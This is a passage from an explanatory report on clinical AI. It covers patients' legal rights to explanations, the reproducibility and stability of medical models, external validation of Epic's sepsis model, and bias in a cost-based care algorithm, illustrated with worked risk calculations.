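A patient whom triage software placed low in an emergency department's queue could ask the hospital for an explanation if the decision significantly affected her and she thought it had harmed her health. The software would still fall under Annex III even if it was also a medical device. The woman with the lung scan could not rely on Article 86, even though the software that read her scan is high-risk. The bowel cancer patient could not either, except perhaps if a public authority used her score to decide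 whether she was entitled to a colonoscopy.

Even a successful request may not get an explanation of how the software reached its suggestion. The hospital might say that the software suggested a low priority and that a nurse agreed after measuring the patient's pulse and breathing. This would describe only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same classification of systems, so it is doubtful whether a patient could use it any earlier.

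### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

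The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

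For the bowel cancer patient, an explanation of this kind might state what her risk would have been with a normal haemoglobin. It would combine model logic with a case-level explanation. It would also have to be faithful to the calculation, because a plausible but inaccurate account would not describe the procedure "actually applied".

Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a doctor usually makes the final decision. Human oversight is meant to protect patients, but on this reading it may weaken their claim to an explanation.

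An earlier ruling by the same court, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), limits this problem. In that case, a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a hospital that referred every patient whose score was above a threshold might not avoid the rule by having a doctor sign the forms. The rule would probably not apply if the doctor examined the patient, considered the other evidence and sometimes decided against the software. Neither ruling concerned medicine, so a court could treat a clinical risk score differently from a credit score.

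### What the doctor must tell the patient

The doctor's duty comes mainly from the law of informed consent, which applies whether or not the software is a device. In the United Kingdom the leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not warn her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during a vaginal birth. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

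The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of a recommended treatment's material risks and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

About half of US states apply a similar test, which goes back to *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Most of the others use a professional standard, under which a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same situation. A patient who sues must usually also show that she would have chosen differently if she had known.

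Neither *Montgomery* nor *Canterbury* concerned software, and it is uncertain when the use of AI is itself material. The main argument against requiring doctors to disclose it is that consent law covers a treatment's risks and alternatives, not each step by which the doctor formed her opinion. Doctors do not usually tell patients which textbook they consulted or which machine analysed the blood.

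The argument for disclosure is stronger when the recommendation depends mainly on the software, or when the doctor knows that nobody has tested the tool in patients like this one. A reasonable patient could well give the recommendation less weight if she knew either of these things. The argument is also stronger when a patient asks whether a computer was involved or has said that she distrusts AI, because the doctor then knows that it matters to her.

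Under the professional standard, whether a doctor must tell a patient about AI depends more on what other doctors do. If few of them mention it, a doctor who doesn't has probably met the standard, but her duty could grow as professional practice changes.

The woman with the 20% risk needs to know the risks of colonoscopy and that there may be alternatives, such as a stool test. She also needs to know how likely she is to have cancer, since that is the reason for the examination. If the estimate comes only from the software, her doctor can hardly explain that reason without mentioning the software. The doctor probably does not have to explain how the model calculated the number, but hiding a known weakness that made the number unreliable for this patient would be hard to defend.

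The Supreme Court added in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable. A British doctor therefore need not present every option that software lists. But if the doctor considered the hormone treatment that Mary preferred in Bjerring and Busch's example a reasonable option for her, a low ranking would not justify leaving it out.

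### American laws on disclosing the use of AI

Some states now require disclosure by statute. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic or doctor's office produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with instructions for contacting a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. It also does not cover a risk score that a doctor discusses with her patient in her own words.

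Texas law goes further. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients so and to review the records the AI creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment by the day they first provide that service or treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

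Texas law would therefore entitle the bowel cancer patient to learn that her doctor had used AI, while California's AB 3030 would not require this disclosure if the doctor told her the result in person. Neither state's disclosure statute would require the doctor to explain what the 20% was based on.

### The Chinese debate on the duty to inform

Article 1219 of China's Civil Code requires medical staff to explain a patient's condition and the medical measures they are taking. For surgery and for "special" examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. Special examinations include those that carry some danger, so a colonoscopy could well qualify. This duty is separate from the duty to treat competently. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after an operation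 to remove a fatty lump. The hospital had treated the patient properly, but the court found that it had violated the patient's rights by not disclosing the specific risk of damage to the eyelid muscle.

Zhang argues that AI enlarges this duty. Besides explaining why she recommended a plan, a doctor would have to explain which data or factors the AI's recommendation rested on and why she adopted or rejected it. Zhang thinks doctors will often be unable to do this because they cannot follow the model's logic. Some may protect themselves by giving patients exhaustive technical details, which could leave patients too confused for their consent to be valid.

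China's regulators put decision-support software with a less proven algorithm in the highest device class, but the class does not determine what the doctor must explain. Zhang proposes sorting medical AI into four levels by how much it decides and how much it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The duty to inform and legal liability would vary by level.

Zhang argues for the wider duty, but it does not appear in the text of Article 1219. The court cases and incidents Zhang uses to show the need for it concern forged prescriptions, recordings of consultations and two deaths after robot-assisted surgery, which have little to do with explaining a model's output. Zhang recommends judging what to disclose by an Australian test that, like *Montgomery*, considers both the average patient and the particular one. Under that test, a patient who asks about the AI should get an answer,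 but a patient with no interest in it might need only the risks, the alternatives and the clinical reasons.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Sense of "basis" |
|---|---|---|
| US device law, criterion 4 | Developers who want to avoid device regulation must let a professional review the basis of a recommendation | Model logic in outline, validation evidence and some case-level explanation |
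| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record systems must give selected users a description of the predictive tools they supply | Mainly validation evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Manufacturers must give hospitals instructions and a system that staff can oversee | Validation evidence, with help in explaining outputs "where applicable" |
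| AI Act, Article 86, for Annex III systems only | Hospitals must explain a decision to a patient who considers it harmful and asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Hospitals must inform a patient who asks about a solely automated decision | Model logic as applied to the patient's own data |
| Consent in the UK and about half of US states | Doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives | Clinical reasons, and validation evidence if it is material |
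| Consent in most other US states | Doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would | Whatever professional practice includes |
| California AB 3030 | Providers must tell patients when generative AI wrote a clinical message that no professional reviewed | None |
| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Practitioners and providers must tell patients that they use AI | None |
| China's Civil Code, Article 1219 | Doctors must explain the condition and measures, plus risks and alternatives for special procedures | Clinical reasons; Zhang would add the factors behind the AI's recommendation |

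## Checking whether the result would come out the same again

The accuracy figure a doctor quotes to a patient may not come out the same if somebody checks it, either because the study behind it contained an error or because the hospital now runs a different version of the software. The patient's own result can vary too. Another model that did just as well in testing might give her a different risk, and a language model might give a different answer if the doctor asked again. These problems have different causes, so a hospital that has ruled out one still has to check for the others.

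### Whether other researchers can reproduce the study

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google published a study in *Nature* of a system that reads mammograms. They reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked in populations other than the one it was trained on. They did not release the code, because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware".

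Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected in the same journal that nobody could repeat the work from the written description. The system combined three networks, and for two of them the original article omitted basic training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. It also omitted the settings the developers used to randomly alter the training images, which can considerably affect performance. Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that privacy rules can prevent developers from sharing scans. In that case, they said, developers should release the model's predictions and the true labels, so that others can recalculate the statistics, and should let some independent investigators see the data.

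Google's researchers supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They replied that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets, and that another group had already published results on it. They would not release the remaining code, which they considered of little scientific value, or the trained model. They argued that releasing the model would put a medical device into circulation without a regulator's review, and that its parameters might reveal something about the patients in the training data. They also wanted medical software to remain a viable business.

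The addendum answered the complaint about settings, but a team that used those settings to train its own network would get different weights from the ones Google tested. To check the original result, outsiders must either get the original model or have Google run it on scans they choose. Google's safety argument is a good reason not to post the model online for anyone to use, but a weaker reason to refuse a few independent investigators. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports further studies at several centres, but two of the researchers had signed Google's reply, so this is not an independent reproduction.

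Outsiders can check few medical models in this way. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 268 studies from five leading radiology journals in 2022. Researchers had made the model available in 73.3% of the studies that used traditional regression, where they only had to print the formula or its weights. The share was 11.5% for deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

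Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, found that 12.2% of 3,967 papers on clinical prediction models shared their code, rising to 15.8% of those from 2025. All the papers cited a well-known reporting guideline, so sharing is probably rarer elsewhere. The shared code was often hard to reuse. Only 21.6% of the repositories specified which versions of other software the code needed, and different versions can change the results. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that health AI papers on electronic health records shared code least often. The bowel cancer model in the worked example uses such records.

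### Leakage from the test into the model

A study that anyone can rerun may still be wrong. One common reason is data leakage, in which the data contain a link between features and outcome that will not exist for new patients, so test results look too good. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers in total. They consider this a minimum because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. When they corrected the leakage in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models no longer did substantially better than logistic regression.

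An invented example shows how leakage inflates accuracy. Suppose a model that reads scans is right for 75% of patients who were not in its training data. Its developers test it on 1,000 scans, but 400 of these come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The model has learned features peculiar to those patients' bodies and gets all 400 right. It gets 450 of the other 600 right, which is 75%. The developers report an accuracy of 85% (850 out of 1,000). In the clinic every patient is new, so the accuracy falls to 75%.

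Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage, and one of them is easy to miss in medical records. One study predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it. A bowel cancer model would have the same fault if its features included an appointment at a bowel clinic, because a doctor makes that appointment after she suspects something.

A hospital can ask the supplier whether any patient was in both the training and test data, whether every feature would have been in the record on the day of the prediction, and whether the test records are more recent than the training records. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a form with 21 such questions. The hospital can also test the tool on its own recent patients, whom the developers cannot have used for training.

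If only the developers have tested the tool, the doctor can truthfully tell a patient what accuracy the developers report and that nobody else has confirmed it. If the hospital has not ruled out leakage, she should not tell the patient that the tool is right that often, because its true accuracy could be much lower.

### Whether an equally good model would give the same number

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 techniques for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.66 million patients in England. The techniques included neural networks, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and QRISK3, a regression model that British doctors use. All but one of the models used the same features.

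All the models had a C statistic of about 0.87, which means that, given one patient who later developed the disease and one who did not, each model gives the first patient the higher risk about 87% of the time. But patients with a risk of about 10% under QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% under a neural network. These gaps can change treatment. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above a threshold of 7.5%, and another model would put 57.8% of them below it.

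The C statistic misses such differences because it depends only on the order of the risks. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 50% to everyone who stays healthy and 50.2% or 50.3% to everyone who falls ill. The model would have a perfect C statistic, but its risks would be useless to a patient.

Part of the gap between the models arose because many patients had moved away or died before the ten years were up, and the common machine learning models counted them all as free of the disease. These models therefore predicted risks that were too low. A calibration check that allowed for the missing follow-up revealed the error, so the models were not really as good as QRISK3.

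*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* avoids this problem by comparing variants of the QRISK model with one another. Among women with a risk of 9–10% in the simplest variant, 95% had a risk between 4.4% and 16.3% in the fullest one, which included more risk factors, the calendar year and the region, and filled in missing values differently. The C statistic hardly changed. The calendar year mattered most, because the disease had been getting rarer. Some of the spread therefore comes from better information rather than arbitrary choices, but a doctor who has only one of the numbers cannot tell how much a reasonable change to the model would alter it.

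The number also depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends a check for this called bootstrapping, which developers can do with the data they already have. The following example uses invented figures to show how it would work for the 62-year-old woman.

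1. The developers score her record with the finished model and get 20%.
2. They draw records at random from the original training data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a dataset of the same size. Some patients appear in it two or three times and others not at all, which imitates collecting a different sample of patients.
3. They build a new model from this dataset by the same method as before, including any automatic choice of features and settings.
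4. They score the woman's unchanged record with the new model and get 12%.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have at least 200 new models, and keep all the scores.
6. They look at the spread. The middle 95% of her scores run from 9% to 31%.

The developers can also calculate how far the new scores are from the original on average. If p is the original score and p₁ to p_B are the scores from B new models, then:

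average difference = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

For example, five new models might give 12%, 17%, 19%, 24% and 28%. These differ from 20% by 8, 3, 1, 4 and 8 percentage points, so the average difference is 4.8 points.

Riley and Collins tried the check on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. When they built it from 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, the average difference was about 0.3 percentage points. With 300 patients and 21 deaths, it was 3 points, and a patient whose original predicted risk was 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%. Even with 752 patients, the minimum sample size under their own formula, a predicted risk of 40% ranged from about 20% to 60%. A dataset large enough to get the average risk right can therefore still be too small to give reliable predictions for individual patients.

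The software's settings also mattered. A random forest built from the same 752 patients had an average difference of 4.7 points with the default settings. When Riley and Collins limited each tree to a depth of three, the difference fell to 1.9 points.

A narrow spread does not show that a risk estimate is correct. If the developers had counted everyone who moved away as healthy, each new model would have the same error, and all the scores would be too low. Bootstrapping also uses only one method of building a model, so it would not reveal the differences between methods that Li and colleagues found.

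A doctor cannot do this check herself because it requires the training data, but the hospital can ask the supplier for a plot of the new scores against the original ones. If the hospital has access to a second tool for the same disease, it can also score a set of patients with both and count how many cross the threshold for action.

The woman's 20% score can be calibrated even though a new model would have scored many of the patients who got 20% differently. If the hospital has checked the calibration, her doctor can tell her that about 20 in 100 patients with her result have cancer. The doctor should not present the 20% as a measurement of the woman, like her haemoglobin. The doctor could add that the same method, applied to a slightly different set of past patients, might have given her a figure from about 10% to 30%.

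How much this uncertainty affects the decision depends on the threshold. If the hospital offers a colonoscopy to anyone above 5%, almost all the new models would lead to the same offer. If the threshold were 15%, a fair number would lead to a different decision, and the doctor should tell the patient this and give more weight to her symptoms and blood counts.

### Whether the same system gives the same answer twice

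Once the developers stop changing a risk score, it normally gives the same number for the same record. Most image readers also give the same result for the same image, although a second scan of the same patient is a new input and may get a different score. Language models usually pick each fragment of text at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely fragment. At zero it should always pick the most likely one, but *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains why answers from a cloud service can vary even then. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and the service may send the same question to different hardware. If these differences change one fragment early in an answer, everything after it can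 change too.

A model's answers to examination questions can vary little from run to run. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested each of 13 models three times on the same 1,273 questions. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of questions got the same answer every time. One model, JEV, scored close to 88% in each run but changed its answer to 24 questions, so a steady overall score can hide changes in individual answers.

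Variation can be greater when the model has to assess a patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a system ten times on each of 190 patients' records and rated its output as highly consistent for only 27 patients. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* gave several models the same 54 cases three times and marked each answer out of 15. GPT-5.1, since superseded, had a middling average, but its marks varied the most, differing by 11 points on one case.

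Newer systems called agents can also place orders in a record system. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave two small, freely available models 50 simulated tasks and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all of them. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. At a temperature close to zero, its orders differed in 11 of the 21 tasks in which it placed any. Both models failed most of the tasks, and the researchers warn that the rates do not carry over to other models. The usual scoring missed much of the variation, because in 22 of the 43 tasks it counted all five runs as failures even though the orders differed.

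Answers can also depend on wording that makes no medical difference. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared the advice of five models with that of physicians. When a patient wrote "it seems I have both diarrhea and constipation", none of the models recommended further medical resources. When the researchers changed "I have" to "I might have", all five did, while the majority view among the physicians stayed the same. In another case, a patient had found it painful and difficult to swallow for a week, and more tentative wording led to recommendations for too little care.

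Giving a model good sources does not remove this effect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Wallace, 2026) gave models documents chosen by experts and asked about the same treatment in a positive or a negative way. Pairs of questions with opposite framing led to contradictory conclusions significantly more often than pairs with the same framing. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested 16 general and medical models on reworded questions and found that training a model for medicine does not reliably help either.

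A doctor can do a rough check by asking the same question several times, in a new conversation each time, and then rewording it. She should compare the recommended actions and ignore harmless differences in phrasing. If the recommendations differ, the result is unstable, but a few matching ones are only weak evidence that it is stable. If a model gives a different recommendation one time in ten, the chance that three attempts will all miss it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. After 20 attempts the chance is about 12%. Before buying a tool, a hospital should therefore run a fixed set of cases through it many times and measure how often the recommended action changes. The hospital also has to check whether the answers are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

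If the answers vary, the doctor cannot truthfully tell a patient that "the AI recommends" a particular treatment, because she would be reporting one answer among several. She can say that she used a program to check for possibilities she might have missed and that its answers were inconsistent. Her recommendation then has to rest on clinical reasons. Doctors also disagree, but a doctor can explain how she reached her view, and the patient can question her about it.

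### Whether it is still the same model after an update

A result can change when developers retrain a model, correct faults or adjust thresholds. A hospital can also change it without touching the model, for instance by switching to a laboratory that reports haemoglobin in different units. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making* put 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer to chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven of them, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines and others took them further away. New versions had come out between the two tests, but random variation could also explain some of the changes. Separating the two would require repeating each question several times with each version.

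An update can be more accurate on average and still be worse for some patients. Suppose an old version is right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and a new one in 910. The new version may have corrected 40 errors and made 30 new ones. If most of the new errors are in one group of patients, those patients are worse off. Before accepting an update, a hospital should run both versions on the same cases and look at every case where the recommended action changed.

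To do this, and to answer a patient's questions later, the hospital needs a version record that stores the date, model version, input, output and threshold in use for each result. For a language model, it should also store the exact question, any standing instructions and the temperature. Suppliers of general chatbots can change the model without changing the product's name, so the hospital's contract should require a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

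Since December 2022, US law has let FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, so that the developer can agree on future changes in advance. According to FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will test each one and what result it must achieve, and assess the risks. The developer of an image reader might plan to retrain it on pictures from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of scans. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application, but a significant change outside it usually does. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale.

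These plans apply only to regulated devices. If the bowel cancer model met the criteria for exemption, no regulator would review its updates, and the hospital would have to require the same information in its contract. Even with a plan, the doctor may not hear about a change, so the software should display the version and the date of the last update next to the result.

Suppose that the woman with the 20% risk postpones her colonoscopy, and three months later the software gives her 14%. Before telling her that her risk has fallen, her doctor should check the version record. If the supplier has updated the model, the hospital can score her old blood counts with the new version. If they also give 14%, the doctor should tell her that the number fell because the software changed, and that she is no less likely to have cancer than before. If the hospital has kept no record of versions, the doctor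 can say only that the drop is unexplained and is no reason to cancel the colonoscopy.

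## Working out what the result means for one patient, and where bias enters

The flag on the 62-year-old woman's record shows only that her score was above a threshold. To tell her how likely she is to have bowel cancer, her doctor needs to know how often patients with the same result turned out to have it, and whether those patients were like her.

### From a flag to a chance of cancer

Suppliers usually describe a tool by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Suppose the bowel cancer model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Both figures start from the diagnosis and give the chance of a flag. The woman already has the flag and wants to know the chance of the diagnosis. The easiest way to work this out is to count whole people:

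1. The hospital runs the model on the records of 10,000 people. If 1% have bowel cancer, 100 people have it and 9,900 do not.
2. The model flags 80% of the 100 people with cancer, which is 80, and misses the other 20.
3. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 people without cancer, which is 495.
4. It therefore flags 575 people, of whom 80 have cancer. That is about 14 in every 100.

This share is the positive predictive value:

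positive predictive value = true flags / all flags = 80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

A model with 95% specificity wrongly flags 5% of people without cancer. Because these people outnumber those with cancer by 99 to 1, false flags far outnumber correct ones. The chance that a flag is right is therefore far below 95%, though it is easy to confuse with specificity.

The share also depends on how common the disease is among the people whose records the hospital scores. If only 0.4% of them have cancer, the same model gives a different answer:

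| Out of 10,000 people | 1% have cancer | 0.4% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 40 |
| True flags | 80 | 32 |
| False flags | 495 | 498 |
| Flagged people who have cancer | about 14 in 100 | about 6 in 100 |
| Unflagged people who have cancer | 20 of 9,425 | 8 of 9,470 |

A doctor at the second hospital who quoted the 14% from a supplier's leaflet would be telling her patients that their chance of cancer was more than twice the real figure. The second column is close to Geisinger's programme, in which 6.42% of flagged patients had cancer.

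In the last row, about 1 in 470 unflagged people at the first hospital has cancer. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the rate was only 1 in 100 before anyone ran the model, and the unflagged group still contains a fifth of all the cancers.

### Why her own figure is 20%

The 14% is an average over everyone the model flagged, from patients just above the threshold to those with the highest scores. The 575 flagged patients might divide like this:

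| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 100 | 30 |
| About 20% | 150 | 30 |
| About 6% | 325 | 20 |
| All flagged patients | 575 | 80 |

A doctor who knows only that the software flagged the woman should use 14%. If the doctor also knows that the predicted risk was 20%, the 150 patients in the second row are a better comparison. The right figure to quote is then 20%, provided that about 30 of those 150 patients actually have cancer, meaning that the model is calibrated at the hospital where the woman is a patient.

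The hospital can check this by taking past patients with predicted risks near 20% and counting how many had cancer. If 40 out of 200 did, the prediction was right on average. If only 18 did, patients with this result have a 9% chance of cancer, and the doctor should tell the woman 9%. A count of 40 out of 200 is still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 26%, and a hospital that scores 10,000 people would find only about 150 with predictions near 20%.

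A lower rate of cancer can cause this sort of error. Suppose the developers built the model where 1% of people had cancer, and the woman's hospital has a rate of 0.4%. The correction is simplest in odds, which compare the chance of having the disease with the chance of not having it. A risk of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then:

corrected odds = 0.25 × (0.4 / 99.6) / (1 / 99) ≈ 0.10

Odds of 0.10 are a risk of about 9%. This correction assumes that blood counts and other features have the same range at both hospitals, both among patients with cancer and among those without it. If the second hospital has less cancer because its patients are younger, and the model uses age, its estimates already reflect part of the difference and the correction would count that part twice. Counting its own cases is therefore safer for the hospital than relying on the formula.

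The doctor also needs to know which features the model uses. If the woman has rectal bleeding and the model does not use symptoms, the 20% is probably too low for her. If her haemoglobin has fallen and the model uses haemoglobin, the 20% already reflects the fall, so the doctor should not raise the figure because of it.

### What happened when hospitals tested a sepsis model

External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times that the developers did not use. In one well-known case, Epic Systems, which makes electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

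*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores with their own definition of sepsis, which 2,552 of the stays met.

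At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of them, or about 12 in 100, compared with about 7 in 100 of all stays. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. It identified only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

The model's AUROC, also called the C statistic, was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic's documents give a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but considers the company's definition, based on billing codes alone, too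 imprecise to matter to patients.

Later tests of this first version gave widely varying results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

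Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines decision trees, whereas the first version used a form of regression. Each hospital adjusts the second version to its own past patients before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the second version did better than the first at every site.

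To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that caught 60% of cases | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

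A score of 30 was more than twice this threshold in Michigan but below it at Emory. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan, yet a flag at MetroHealth was more likely to be right, because the model's specificity was much higher there. So a hospital cannot work out its positive predictive value from its own rate of sepsis and another hospital's specificity.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version in a group of nine hospitals for almost six months without showing staff the scores. Like MeScore's, the scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, however high the threshold was set.

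An overall AUROC can also mislead doctors about a particular kind of patient. Dutta and colleagues report 0.89 for all 198,494 visits, but in two-thirds of these the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Telling them apart from very ill patients is fairly easy. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor on a ward should therefore ask for the results from wards.

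According to Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. TechTarget reports that a review of 22 external validations of Epic's tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the second version saves lives.

### Who is in the data

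Bias here means error that consistently affects some groups of patients more than others. It can enter when developers or testers have data from few patients of a certain kind, such as those imaged on the old scanner in the earlier example.

The sepsis studies offer much less evidence for some groups of patients than for others. Dutta and colleagues had 4,520 sepsis cases among White patients, 495 among Black patients and 36 among patients they classed as multiracial or other. They scored how well the model balanced finding cases against false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausible range for that score was 0.22 to 0.25 for White patients and 0.09 to 0.32 for the smallest group, so the model could have been much worse for the smallest group than for White patients, or better.

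A test that finds no significant difference between groups may have been too small to detect one. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared how well research models performed across patient groups on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. Only 689 of the 5,000 skin images in the comparison by skin colour showed the two darkest skin types. The researchers found no significant difference in AUROC by skin type, but a difference typically had to be about 0.07 to reach significance. They state that such a result is not evidence of equal performance.

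Patients can also be missing from the data because of how a hospital works. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so the accuracy figures do not cover those patients.

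A doctor can see some of these gaps. She knows whether her patient has had a blood count, and she can compare the patient's age, sex and place of care with the description of the people in the tests. But she can't tell how many cases a subgroup result is based on unless the supplier or hospital publishes the number.

### What the developers counted as illness

A model with plenty of data on every group can still be biased if its label measures something other than the illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them.

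The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the software predicted future health care costs as a substitute for those needs, because sicker people usually cost more. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The model learned this pattern from the records and gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted.

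Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified. To estimate what the share would be without the bias, the researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share rose to 46.5%.

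The gap appeared only when the researchers compared patients with the same score. Comparing average costs would not have revealed it. Black patients at this hospital cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illness. They also had more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

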